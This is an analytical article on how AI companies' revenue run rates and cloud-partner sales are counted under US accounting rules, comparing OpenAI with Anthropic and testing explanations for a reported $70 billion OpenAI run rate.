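A run rate can underestimate the next year's revenue if the company keeps growing. If the fast-growing translation company kept up 20% a month, it would earn about $100 million in the following year, almost four times its highest run rate (own calculation). If growth stopped on 31 December, it would earn about $27.6 million. Whether growth continues matters far more than which formula is used.

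Cape Fear Advisors found the same for Anthropic. They multiplied third-quarter revenue by four to get $67.8 billion, then used that to estimate the next year's revenue. The estimate was about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, but $193 billion or more at every growth rate they measured from the filing. Using the September run rate of $71 billion instead would have raised the starting point by only 5%.

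A run rate is therefore a useful early indication of a fast-growing company's current size, especially in the weeks before it publishes its accounts. It is a poor basis for a valuation unless the company also discloses its recorded revenue and how it calculates the run rate. In October, OpenAI's investors had the run rate, but the public had neither the third-quarter results nor the formula.

Four questions help with any run rate:

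- Which period did the company scale up, and did it include a launch, a price change or a holiday? For OpenAI, the press has reported the type of formula but not the exact dates.
- Which products does it cover? Companies also publish run rates for single products, such as the $2.5 billion that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had exceeded by February, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. These are usually part of the company's total, so adding them to it would count the same sales twice.
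- What share is under contract? Morningstar lists committed usage among the things that investors will want to know about Anthropic. A customer who has agreed to spend a minimum amount over the year provides much firmer revenue than one who happened to spend it last month. OpenAI has not published this share.
- Which sales does it include? Two companies can use the same formula and the same dates and still get different results if one of them counts the full price of sales made through cloud partners.

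## Deciding whether sales through cloud partners count in full

Many companies already buy computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and find it easier to add an AI model to that bill than to sign a separate contract with the model's developer. An accounting rule determines whether the developer's revenue includes the cloud partner's cut of these sales.

Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, illustrates the effect with a customer who buys a $100 AI service through a cloud provider. Under gross counting, which Anthropic uses, the developer counts the full $100 as revenue, according to Mills's account of her explanation.

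McKenna doesn't say how large the cut is, but a Reuters analysis on KSL found that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. The table below uses that percentage and assumes running the model costs the developer $50.

| | Gross counting | Net counting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Partner's cut, as an expense | $16 | Not shown |
| Cost of running the model (assumed) | $50 | $50 |
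| Profit | $34 | $34 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 34% | 40% |

The profit in dollars is again the same, but gross counting makes revenue 19% higher and the profit margin lower (own calculations).

Counting partner sales in full can instead raise gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering a product. Anthropic lists the partners' cut under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Sales and marketing is not a direct cost, so the gross margin on this sale would be 50%, compared with 40% under net counting (own calculation). Investors often use gross margin to compare software companies, and Anthropic's method makes the sale look both larger and more profitable.

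Under net counting, revenue also depends on where the customer buys. If a customer who paid the developer $100 directly switches to buying through a cloud partner, the developer's revenue from that customer falls to $84, even though the customer's usage hasn't changed.

### The rule on principals and agents

The rule is part of ASC 606, the revenue standard in US GAAP. It distinguishes between a principal, which itself provides the product to the customer, and an agent, which arranges for someone else to provide it. According to the rule's text on the accounting firm PwC's website, a principal records the full price, while an agent records its fee or commission, which can be the amount it keeps after paying the other party.

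To decide whether it is the principal or an agent, a company first identifies what the customer is buying. A cloud customer might be buying access to one model, or a package that combines the model with storage, security tools and technical support. If a contract covers several separate products, the company can be the principal for some and an agent for others.

The next step is to decide who controls the product before the customer gets it, because that party is the principal, as Deloitte's *10.1 General Considerations* explains. Control means being able to direct the use of the product and obtain substantially all of its remaining benefits. A shop controls the shoes on its shelves because it can sell them to anyone or keep them, while a website that forwards orders to a shoemaker can't do either.

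Control is harder to judge for services, because they usually don't exist until someone performs them. A company can control a service that another firm performs if it has the right to that service and can direct the firm to provide it on the company's behalf. For example, an office manager may hire a cleaning company that sends a subcontractor. If the cleaning company chooses the subcontractor and is responsible for the result, it is the principal, even though its own staff don't do the cleaning.

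When the answer remains unclear, the rule offers three indicators of control:

- Responsibility for delivery: which company has to put things right if the product doesn't do what the customer was promised?
- Inventory risk: which company loses money if the product doesn't sell or the customer returns it?
- Power over price: which company decides what the customer pays?

Deloitte's *Revenue Recognition* explains that the indicators support a conclusion about control and should not lead to a different answer from the definition of control itself, so companies don't simply tally them. Under the older American rule, companies used such indicators to decide directly whether they were the principal.

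In one of the standard's examples, a travel company is a principal because it buys airline seats in advance, must pay for them even if it can't resell them, and sets its own prices. In another, a company that sells restaurant vouchers is an agent because it doesn't buy the vouchers beforehand and the restaurants provide the meals.

In a cloud sale, the developer and the cloud provider each apply the test to themselves. If the developer is the principal in McKenna's example, it records $100 and the provider records its $16 commission. If the provider is the principal, it records $100 and the developer records the $84 the provider pays it. In that second case, the developer is a supplier to the cloud provider, not an agent. Press reports call this net counting too, but the distinction matters for OpenAI's sales through Microsoft.

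GAAP doesn't require the two companies to agree on which of them is the principal. If each concludes that it is, both report the same $100 as revenue, so adding up the AI revenue of developers and cloud companies can count some sales twice.

### How the rule more than halved Groupon's revenue

The voucher example closely resembles the business of Groupon, a website that sold discount vouchers for restaurants, spas and shops and passed part of the price on to them. When Groupon filed for a stock market listing in June 2011, it reported 2010 revenue of $713.4 million, which included the merchants' part.

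SEC staff questioned the method, and in September Groupon restated its revenue without the merchants' share. This cut its 2010 revenue by 56% (own calculation), to $312.9 million, but its loss for that year stayed at about $413 million. Groupon continued to publish the larger amount as "gross billings" and listed its shares in November.

Groupon was applying the older rule, but the reasoning would be much the same today. The merchants cooked the meals and gave the massages, so Groupon was arranging sales for them.

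The case shows that a company can use an accounting method for years while private and then change it within months once the SEC reviews it. Anthropic and OpenAI both face that review. A change would affect Anthropic much less than it did Groupon, whose merchants received more than half of what customers paid. Anthropic's partners keep about 16%, on about half of its sales, so switching to net counting would reduce its revenue by about 8% (own calculation). That is in line with the 6% to 10% that a source familiar with its finances gave Axios.

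### Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google

Anthropic considers itself the principal when a cloud partner sells Claude. It told CNBC in April that the partners are its distribution channel, according to SavvyMonk's *OpenAI's Internal Memo Took Aim at Anthropic. Here's What It Actually Says* (2026). According to Futurum Group, Anthropic accounts for sales through Microsoft's Azure the same way.

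Responsibility for delivery is the strongest part of Anthropic's case. Customers choose Claude by name, and only Anthropic can train the model, correct its faults or replace it with a better one. But Amazon is responsible for running Bedrock, which offers models from many developers, and a customer whose connection fails will call Amazon. If the customer is buying a working cloud service that happens to include Claude, Amazon has a reasonable claim to be the principal.

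Inventory risk is harder to apply because AI answers are generated on request rather than stocked. The closest equivalent is computing capacity that a company has reserved and must pay for whether or not customers use it. Whichever company must pay for idle machines behind Bedrock, Amazon or Anthropic, has a stronger case for counting the sales in full.

As for price, Anthropic would have a good argument for counting the sales in full if Amazon had to charge Anthropic's list prices, and a weaker one if Amazon could set its own price for Claude and absorb the difference.

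The size of the 16% cut doesn't settle whether these sales count in full, even though it looks like a salesman's commission. The original wording of ASC 606 listed payment by commission as a sign that a company was an agent, but a 2016 amendment removed that indicator.

Anthropic's position seems reasonable, mainly because customers want the model itself and no one else can supply it. The contract terms could still change the answer, and they may differ between Amazon and Google.

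Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, with the SEC on 26 October. The cover carries the usual warning that the SEC has not approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate. A company's use of gross counting in such a filing therefore does not prove that the SEC agrees with it. The letters between the SEC and Anthropic, which the SEC publishes after its review, should provide better evidence. Axios expects them to include Anthropic's justification for its accounting.

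### Who paid whom under the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's sales through Microsoft work differently. Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology and, until April 2026, the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud, Azure. Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by selling the models to Azure customers, and OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its own revenue.

On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the same list of changes to the agreement.

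| | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of sales of OpenAI products on Azure | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of OpenAI's revenue | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's license | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's sales through other clouds | Restricted | Allowed for all products |

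The announcement gives neither the percentage nor the cap. The news site Index.vn puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of revenue. The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Under the previous version of the agreement, they were to stop once an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most work.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes a trade in which OpenAI gave up Microsoft's payments to it from Azure sales and Microsoft gave up its exclusivity, which let OpenAI sell through Amazon and others.

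Microsoft's license explains why OpenAI never counted Azure sales in full. Microsoft ran the models on its own servers, sold them as part of its own cloud service and billed the customers. Because it had the right to use the technology, it probably controlled the service before customers received it, which would make Microsoft the principal and OpenAI a supplier that earned a royalty. If so, OpenAI recorded only its share because the accounting rule largely required it, not because it was being especially cautious.

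Since the amendment, OpenAI has recorded no revenue when Azure customers buy its models. Before it, Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of those sales. If that share was also 20%, OpenAI would have recorded $20 when a customer spent $100. That $20 would have been almost all profit, because Microsoft paid to run the models.

This also complicates restating OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method. Anthropic counts all of a $100 partner sale as revenue and receives about $84 of it, but OpenAI receives none of the money from an Azure sale made since the amendment. A total that included those Azure sales would be a poor measure of OpenAI's revenue, though it would usefully show how much customers spend on OpenAI's models.

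Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects a $70bn revenue run rate by year-end, Bloomberg reports*, relays The Information's account that the $40 billion run rate for mid-August included revenue OpenAI used to receive from Microsoft's Azure sales. OpenAI had stopped receiving that revenue around April, so it doesn't belong in an August run rate. If the account is right, the August and September figures were calculated on different bases.

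### What Microsoft's accounts show

Microsoft's annual report offers a partial check on OpenAI's figures. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to the end of June 2026, including OpenAI's revenue-share payments, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, equal to about three months of that revenue.

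The $24.1 billion is what Microsoft earned from OpenAI, probably mostly for computing. It is not Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, more than half of it in the second half of the year because the company was growing, and about $12.5 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue for Microsoft's financial year, which runs from July to June, was therefore between about $19 billion and $25.5 billion. If OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of all this revenue, the payments came to roughly $3.8 billion to $5.1 billion, or at most about a fifth of the $24.1 billion (own calculations).

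Separately, OpenAI could in principle show these payments as an expense or subtract them from its revenue. For a ChatGPT subscription, the rule on principals and agents favors showing them as an expense, because OpenAI provides the service and sets the price, while Microsoft has no part in the sale and only a contractual right to some of the money.

### What OpenAI leaves out

The October reports do not settle whether OpenAI excludes sales through partners such as Amazon and Google, as Reuters says, or records its share of "certain partner sales", as Mills writes. An earlier Axios article, citing The Information, names Microsoft as an example of such a partner.

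The table applies each description to a $100 purchase.

| What the customer buys | OpenAI's revenue according to Axios | OpenAI's revenue according to Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT subscription from OpenAI | $100 | $100 |
| OpenAI model on Azure, before the amendment | OpenAI's share | Nothing, if Microsoft is among the partners |
| OpenAI model on Azure, since the amendment | Nothing, as Microsoft pays no share | Nothing |
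| OpenAI model through Amazon | OpenAI's share, or $100 if Amazon isn't one of the "certain" partners | Nothing |

The two descriptions give the same result for current Azure sales but differ on Amazon, where OpenAI expects to grow. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reports that Amazon had become the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

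The Reuters description can't be literally true of OpenAI's recorded revenue. If Amazon sells OpenAI's models and pays OpenAI for them, OpenAI has to record that income under GAAP. It could leave the income out of its run rate, which no accounting rule governs, but a company raising money has little reason to do so. More likely, Reuters was describing net counting loosely and meant that OpenAI leaves out its partners' share of the sale. Reuters may also have written the sentence mainly to explain what Anthropic includes, since Amazon and Google are Anthropic's main cloud partners.

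Independent analysts also say that OpenAI counts its revenue net. Evans (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic reports revenue before subtracting payments to the partners that run its models, whereas OpenAI reports it after subtracting them.

The word "certain" in the Axios article could be important because the rule applies to each arrangement separately, so OpenAI may record a share of one partner's sales and the full price of another's. Amazon looks more like a distributor than Microsoft did. If OpenAI is responsible for the service and sets its price, it could be the principal in Amazon's sales and would then have to count them in full. The reports don't establish whether these conditions are met.

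### OpenAI's complaint about Anthropic

In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in a memo to employees that gross counting inflated Anthropic's $30 billion run rate by about $8 billion. SavvyMonk quotes her objection to Anthropic's "grossing up rev share with Amazon and Google". Her correction would have reduced Anthropic's figure to $22 billion and put OpenAI, at about $25 billion, back in the lead.

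Anthropic had no immediate comment for Axios but later told CNBC that it is the principal and the cloud partners are a distribution channel. That explanation answers the charge that Anthropic's method is improper but, as SavvyMonk relays it, doesn't address the $8 billion.

The $8 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the later reports. If partners keep 16% of each sale, they would have to make $50 billion in sales to keep $8 billion, and Anthropic's whole run rate at the time was far less than $50 billion (own calculation). With the 6% to 10% range from Axios's source, the difference would be $1.8 billion to $3 billion. OpenAI may also have subtracted other payments, such as what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google for computing. The Decoder noted at the time that nobody outside the companies could verify the memo's claims.

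Dresser also wrote that OpenAI reports its "Microsoft rev share net", which she considered closer to the standards for listed companies. The phrase is ambiguous because OpenAI and Microsoft were paying each other in April. SavvyMonk takes it to mean that OpenAI recorded only its share of Azure sales. It could also mean that OpenAI subtracts its payments to Microsoft from its revenue. At 20%, a net run rate of $50 billion would then be $62.5 billion before those payments, which would explain a good part of the $20 billion gap (own calculation). SavvyMonk's reading is more likely, because Dresser was comparing OpenAI's treatment of Microsoft with Anthropic's treatment of its distributors.

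Dresser's point about listed companies is weak. ASC 606 applies the same test to private and listed companies, and many listed companies count partner sales in full. Match Group, which owns the dating app Tinder, records the full price of subscriptions bought through Apple's and Google's app stores and shows the stores' fees as a cost. The Groupon case supports her warning that the SEC may reject counting sales in full, but Groupon sold vouchers for other companies' products, while Anthropic sells its own products.

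### How both companies can comply

McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions because their customer contracts and their arguments to the SEC may differ. Lucas Ward, who runs the financial verification company Oath, called accounting "more of an art than a science".

A company must apply the test to the facts of each contract and persuade its auditors that the result is right, so it can't simply choose the method that gives the number it prefers. Judgment matters most when the evidence conflicts, for example when the developer maintains the model but the cloud provider sets the price.

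The difference in how OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners probably comes more from their contracts than from their judgment. Microsoft has a license to run and sell OpenAI's models as part of its own service, whereas Anthropic describes its partners as distributors, so each company can be right about its own sales.

OpenAI's arrangement with Amazon will be a better test of whether the two companies also interpret the rule differently. In her memo, Dresser called Amazon a "scaled distribution channel", much the same description Anthropic used to justify gross counting. A sales executive's wording doesn't determine the accounting, but OpenAI will have to explain in its prospectus how it records revenue from such sales. If it concludes that it is the principal, it will have to include Amazon's cut in its revenue, as Anthropic does.

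## Testing the explanations of the $20 billion gap

The two main explanations for the $70 billion figure can be tested with arithmetic. One is that somebody added cloud partners' sales of OpenAI's models in full, to match Anthropic. The other is that an investor applied a 70% growth rate to the wrong starting figure.

If the gap consists of partner sales, customers must be spending about $20 billion a year on OpenAI's models in sales that OpenAI's run rate doesn't count. Most of that money should be going to Microsoft or Amazon. If an investor instead used the wrong starting figure, the missing $20 billion may not exist. But investors should then have known a figure in September that was too high for the end of June and that reaches almost $70 billion after growing by 70%.

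Neither explanation casts doubt on the $50 billion. They differ on whether the $70 billion measured anything real.

### How large the partner sales would have to be

Counting partner sales in full raises OpenAI's figure only by the part of those sales that OpenAI doesn't already record. When a customer pays a partner $100, the adjustment adds $100 if OpenAI records none of it, but only $16 if OpenAI already records $84. In the second case, partners have to sell far more to account for the same gap.

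| Share of the price OpenAI already records | Amount added per $100 sale | Yearly partner sales needed to add $20 billion | Part of those sales already in OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $20 billion | None |
| 20% | $80 | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% | $50 | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 84% | $16 | $125 billion | $105 billion |

These figures are our own calculations. The 84% matches Anthropic's terms, since KSL puts the cut taken by Anthropic's partners at about 16%. OpenAI can't have both those terms and a $20 billion gap, because it would already be recording $105 billion a year from partners, more than twice its whole run rate.

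Even a 50% share is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's customer mix. Friar said that half of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses and half from consumers, so businesses account for about $25 billion of the run rate. Consumers don't buy ChatGPT through cloud partners. If all business customers bought through partners, they would have to pay $45 billion for OpenAI to record $25 billion and leave out $20 billion. OpenAI's share of a partner sale could therefore be 56% at most (own calculation). The real ceiling is lower, because OpenAI also sells to many businesses directly.

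If the whole $25 billion came through partners who kept 16% of what customers paid, customers would have paid about $30 billion, and counting those sales in full would add less than $5 billion (own calculation). Mills's sources said that investors wanted a figure calculated by Anthropic's method. That method can't produce $70 billion if it is applied strictly, to sales on which OpenAI is the principal and the partner takes a commission like that of Anthropic's partners.

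Partner sales can fill the gap only if OpenAI records little or none of them as revenue. This is true of sales of its models on Microsoft's Azure, for which OpenAI has received no payment since the two companies amended their agreement in April. Adding these sales would not match Anthropic's method, but an investor who wanted to know how much customers spend on each company's models might still add them.

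### What Microsoft and Amazon could be selling

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon reports sales of OpenAI's models as a separate item in its accounts.

In 2024, when OpenAI's run rate was $3.4 billion, its share of Microsoft's sales of its models came to about $170 million a year. If that share was 20%, Azure customers were paying about $850 million a year for the models, a quarter of OpenAI's run rate. As a rough estimate, the same proportion of $50 billion would be $12.5 billion, well short of the amount required for this explanation to hold (own calculations).

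This estimate could easily be wrong. If Microsoft paid OpenAI only 10% of its sales, the estimate doubles to $25 billion and covers the whole gap. The proportion may also have changed since 2024. Business customers now account for more of OpenAI's revenue, which suggests more demand on Azure too. But OpenAI also has more products to sell them directly, such as its coding tool Codex.

OpenAI's recorded revenue is another rough check. It was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, and $6.7 billion in the second, although Microsoft's payments stopped around April. If Azure customers had been spending $20 billion a year in the first quarter, a 20% share would have brought OpenAI $1.0 billion in those three months. The rest of its revenue would have had to grow 43% in the following quarter, from $4.7 billion to $6.7 billion (own calculation).

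That would have made the second quarter almost as strong as the third, when revenue grew by nearly 50%. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes the third quarter as a rebound from slower growth. According to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026), OpenAI's president, Brockman, called the six months before that quarter "pretty rough". So Azure customers were probably spending well under $20 billion a year on OpenAI's models at the start of 2026. They could have reached $20 billion by September only if their spending grew very fast.

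Amazon's sales of OpenAI's models are unlikely to explain much of the gap. OpenAI could not sell all its products through other clouds until late April, about five months before the date of the disputed figure. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Mills's September article, and KSL reports that half of it came through cloud partners. To fill the whole $20 billion gap, Amazon's sales of OpenAI's models would have had to reach a yearly pace almost nine times what all of Anthropic's partners sold in 2025 (own calculation).

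Twenty billion dollars of partner sales is therefore possible but on the high side, and nearly all of it would have to be on Azure.

### A starting figure that gives almost $70 billion

On 13 August, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion, citing anonymous people familiar with the company's performance. This was roughly double the run rate at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report. OpenAI declined to comment.

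Multiplying $40 billion by 1.7 gives $68 billion. That fits Axios's "almost $70 billion" and is exactly the number Wheatley gives for the earlier reports.

The multiplication counts some growth twice, though, because the $40 billion figure comes from the middle of the quarter and already includes part of the 70% growth. Sacra dates the same figure to July, which makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it.

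Bloomberg's report also gave careful readers enough information to avoid the mistake. It quoted an internal announcement in which Brockman told staff of the 20% growth in July, a figure Friar repeated in September. Dividing the $40 billion by 1.2 puts the run rate at about $33 billion at the end of June.

The table shows how much depends on the figure chosen for the end of June (own calculations).

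| Run rate assumed for the end of June | Where it comes from | After 70% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $28 billion | $50 billion divided by 1.77, the growth in OpenAI's presentation | $48 billion |
| $33 billion | The August figure with July's 20% growth removed | $57 billion |
| $40 billion | The August figure, used as if it described June | $68 billion |
| $42 billion | An outside estimate that the press repeated in July | $71 billion |

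The first result is $48 billion instead of $50 billion only because Friar's 70% is lower than the presentation's 77%, a difference too small to matter here. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), a note from a research firm that covers private companies, gives a range of $25 billion to $33 billion for the second quarter. That range includes both lower starting figures and excludes both higher ones.

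The $42 billion comes from *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*, 赵's Wallstreetcn article from the end of July, which shows how easily this kind of error happens. 赵 cites an unattributed estimate that the run rate rose from $25 billion to $42 billion during the second quarter, an increase of $17 billion. Friar had just told employees that July had exceeded the whole second quarter. 赵 took this to mean that July alone had added more than $17 billion, and concluded that the run rate was close to $60 billion.

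Two weeks later Bloomberg put the run rate at just over $40 billion, and OpenAI's own documents later showed about $30 billion. The earlier estimate was twice OpenAI's figure because it applied a growth statement without a dollar amount to a starting figure that was too high. The $70 billion figure could easily have come about in the same way two months later.

### The correction of the August figure

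According to 鲍, OpenAI's October documents put the run rate at only about $30 billion at the end of July. The Information's explanation was that the August figure of $40 billion included Microsoft's former payments for Azure sales. Dina relays this explanation but gives no amount.

This is believable partly because two definitions had existed for over a year. According to a report that Willison quotes, a spokesperson said the $10 billion of annual recurring revenue that OpenAI announced in June 2025 excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals. Whoever gave reporters the $40 billion figure a year later seems to have used a broader definition.

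But Microsoft's former payments are too small to explain the whole $10 billion. OpenAI recorded $5.7 billion of revenue in the first quarter, the last full quarter in which it received the payments, or $22.8 billion annualized. Payments of $10 billion a year would have been 44% of that. At a 20% share, they would also have required $50 billion of annual sales on Azure, as much as OpenAI's entire run rate in September (own calculations).

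Different dates may explain part of the gap. If the run rate grew steadily from $30 billion at the end of July to $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $34 billion by mid-August (own calculation). That leaves at least $6 billion unexplained. Microsoft's payments could account for some of it, and the people who spoke to reporters may have rounded up or included products not counted in OpenAI's documents.

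Alternatively, the August figure may have included Azure sales in full, and the source may have loosely described them as revenue OpenAI used to receive. If those sales equaled a quarter of $34 billion, the proportion from 2024, they would add $8.5 billion, for a total of about $42 billion (own calculation). That fits "more than $40 billion" well, but it depends on the same uncertain 20% as before. If this explanation is right, the press was already unknowingly reporting a grossed-up run rate in August.

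### What recorded revenue shows

A company's revenue over three months should be close to one-fourth of its average run rate in that period, so both sets of figures can be checked against OpenAI's accounts. The table assumes that the run rate rose evenly during each quarter (own calculations).

| Quarter | Run rate at the start and end | Revenue this implies | Revenue OpenAI recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
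| Second | $25 billion to $28 billion | $6.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Second | $25 billion to $40 billion | $8.1 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third | $28 billion to $50 billion | $9.8 billion | About $10 billion |
| Third | $40 billion to $68 billion | $13.5 billion | About $10 billion |

The table uses a run rate of $25 billion for the start of the second quarter, which OpenAI had passed by the end of February, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*. The run rate at the end of March was probably a little higher, which would bring the path to $28 billion even closer to the recorded revenue and the path to $40 billion further from it.

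The lower figures match the accounts in both quarters. The higher figures are above the accounts by about a fifth in the second quarter and about a third in the third quarter.

Uneven growth within a quarter can't reconcile the higher run rates with recorded revenue. A run rate of $40 billion for the whole third quarter would produce $10 billion of revenue. To stay within the recorded amount, the run rate would have had to jump from $40 billion to $68 billion on about the last day of September. In the second quarter, it could have reached $40 billion only by growing very little until mid-June and then rising by about $15 billion in two or three weeks.

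The $50 billion figure is much less sensitive to the pattern of growth. If the run rate grew from $28 billion to $50 billion by a constant percentage each month, the implied revenue is $9.5 billion instead of $9.8 billion. If the run rate was only $30 billion at the end of July, implied revenue falls to $9.1 billion (own calculations). That is 9% below what OpenAI recorded, which is a larger gap than in the other cases but not alarming. If OpenAI still excludes large one-time deals from its run rate, as it did in 2025, recorded revenue should be somewhat higher than the run rate implies. The July figure may also be too low, since 20% growth in July would have brought the run rate to about $34 billion.

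This check is only partly independent, because the third-quarter revenue and the run rate both come from OpenAI, and auditors have not yet signed off on its 2026 accounts. Still, a company that invented or inflated its run rate would also have to adjust its recorded revenue to match, which is much harder and legally riskier.

### What recorded revenue leaves open

The comparison shows that the $50 billion, unlike the $70 billion, is calculated on the same basis as OpenAI's accounts. The $70 billion therefore should not be compared with the $10 billion of quarterly revenue, and it was wrong to present it as OpenAI's own revenue.

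It does not show that the $70 billion was wrong as a measure of customer spending, because OpenAI would have recorded the same $10 billion whether Azure customers spent nothing on its models or $20 billion a year.

If customers' total spending did rise from $40 billion to $68 billion a year, they paid about $13.5 billion during the third quarter, and $3.5 billion of it never reached OpenAI's accounts. Most of that $3.5 billion would be in Microsoft's revenue for July to September, but an outsider could not pick it out, because Microsoft's quarterly revenue is many times larger and the company sells a wide range of cloud services.

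Growth rates are a little more useful here. Mills's September article gives growth of more than 70% and a total of almost $70 billion, which implies a run rate of about $41 billion at the end of June. Bloomberg's August report implies about $33 billion for the same date, and reaching $70 billion from there would take growth of 110%.

If both reports described customers' total spending, they contradict each other. That contradiction would be expected if somebody added 70% to the August figure, because they would have treated a mid-August figure as the June one.

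However, this argument depends on the 20% growth in July. The October documents suggest that the run rate rose only from about $28 billion to about $30 billion that month. With growth that slow, the August figure would correspond to about $38 billion at the end of June. Reaching $70 billion from there would take 86% growth (own calculations), which "more than 70%" could describe. Until OpenAI publishes monthly figures, the growth rates are only moderate evidence that the starting figure is wrong.

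### How both explanations could be partly right

The $40 billion reported in August was about 33% higher than the $30 billion in OpenAI's documents, and the $68 billion was 36% higher than the $50 billion. Growth of around 70% would carry an error in the first figure through to the second at almost the same percentage, because the ratio between the right and wrong numbers stays the same when both grow at the same rate.

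If August's $40 billion already included partner revenue, an investor who multiplied it by 1.7 got a figure that included it too, perhaps without realizing it, and nobody needed to add partner sales in September. Someone who knew what the August figure contained could later truthfully tell a reporter that the $70 billion included partners' revenue, which is roughly what Wheatley's source said. The Information's version could also be a truthful account from someone who knew only about the investor's calculation.

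How much of the error comes from each cause again depends on growth in July. With 20% growth that month, the August figure's broader count would have made the estimate about $7 billion too high, and using the figure for the wrong date would have added another $11 billion. With the slower growth in the October documents, the broader count accounts for about $14 billion and the date for only $4 billion (own calculations, using 70% growth throughout and a true figure of $50 billion). KSL's source said that the gap arose "mainly" from the comparison with Anthropic, which could be right with the slower July growth but hardly with 20%.

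It matters more whether the extra money in the August figure was still coming in. The payments from Microsoft that ended in April were no longer part of OpenAI's business by the summer, so multiplying them by 1.7 scaled up revenue that OpenAI no longer received. Azure customers kept spending after April, although OpenAI no longer received a share. If the August figure included all of their spending, and that spending grew as fast as OpenAI's own revenue, the investor's crude calculation would have come close to the true total.

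### Which explanation the evidence favors

The evidence favors the explanation that somebody estimated the reported figure by applying the third quarter's growth to the $40 billion. Investors knew both numbers, the result matches the reported figure, and a very similar mistake had appeared in a published article two months earlier. A new calculation of partner sales is less likely because it would have required Azure figures that Microsoft does not publish. Those sales would also have had to total about $20 billion, while the older data suggest something nearer $12 billion.

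More outlets reported the comparison with Anthropic, but their sources may have been repeating a single explanation circulating among investors that day. The match between $68 billion and the reported figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a proper grossed-up total would have come to nearly the same amount if the August figure already included Azure sales and everything grew at a similar pace.

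Odds of about two to one in favor of the growth-rate calculation seem reasonable. It is considerably more certain that the $70 billion did not come from adjusting only for commissions like those Anthropic pays, because the amounts required would be impossible. Some partner revenue probably entered the $70 billion through the $40 billion.

Knowing how much customers paid Microsoft, Amazon and other partners for OpenAI's models in September 2026 would settle most of the question, but that figure is undisclosed. To fill the $20 billion gap, customers would have had to pay about $1.7 billion that month beyond what OpenAI recorded. If the extra was a few hundred million dollars, the $70 billion figure was a mistake. If it was around $1 billion, the figure was still a mistake, but these payments would account for perhaps $12 billion of the gap.

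OpenAI's prospectus may not include this number, since a company has no obvious need to report sales from which it receives nothing. Microsoft knows what its Azure customers pay and could settle the question by publishing the amount.

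## Comparing OpenAI's revenue with Anthropic's on one basis

Investors wanted to know how OpenAI compared with Anthropic. A fair comparison requires figures for the same date, calculated with the same formula and the same treatment of partner sales, and a check against recorded revenue. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic was ahead on every basis tried below, by 1% to 70% depending on the basis.

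### The same date and formula

When the FT published its report, Anthropic's latest known run rate was the $65 billion it had passed in July. KSL gave that figure in the same article as OpenAI's $50 billion for September. The two-month gap matters because OpenAI's run rate was only about $30 billion at the end of July, according to its own documents.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reports from an amended prospectus of 10 November that Anthropic's run rate was roughly $71 billion in late September and about $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic's September figure is therefore 42% higher than OpenAI's $50 billion for the same month (own calculation).

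The difference in formulas probably has little effect on the comparison. OpenAI seems to use a formula similar to Anthropic's. For the fast-growing translation company, Anthropic's formula gave a run rate 5% higher than multiplying one month's revenue by twelve and 4% lower than multiplying one day's revenue by 365. If OpenAI used the monthly method, its run rate by Anthropic's formula would be about $52 billion, and if it used the daily method, about $48 billion (own calculation). OpenAI can't have multiplied a quarter's revenue by four, because that would have given $40 billion.

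### Recorded revenue as a check

Anthropic recorded nearly $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025, while OpenAI's audited accounts show $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Rijo reports that Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November shows revenue of $11.555 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting that from first-half revenue leaves $4.731 billion for the first quarter.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic without the partners' cut |
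|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $10.7 billion |
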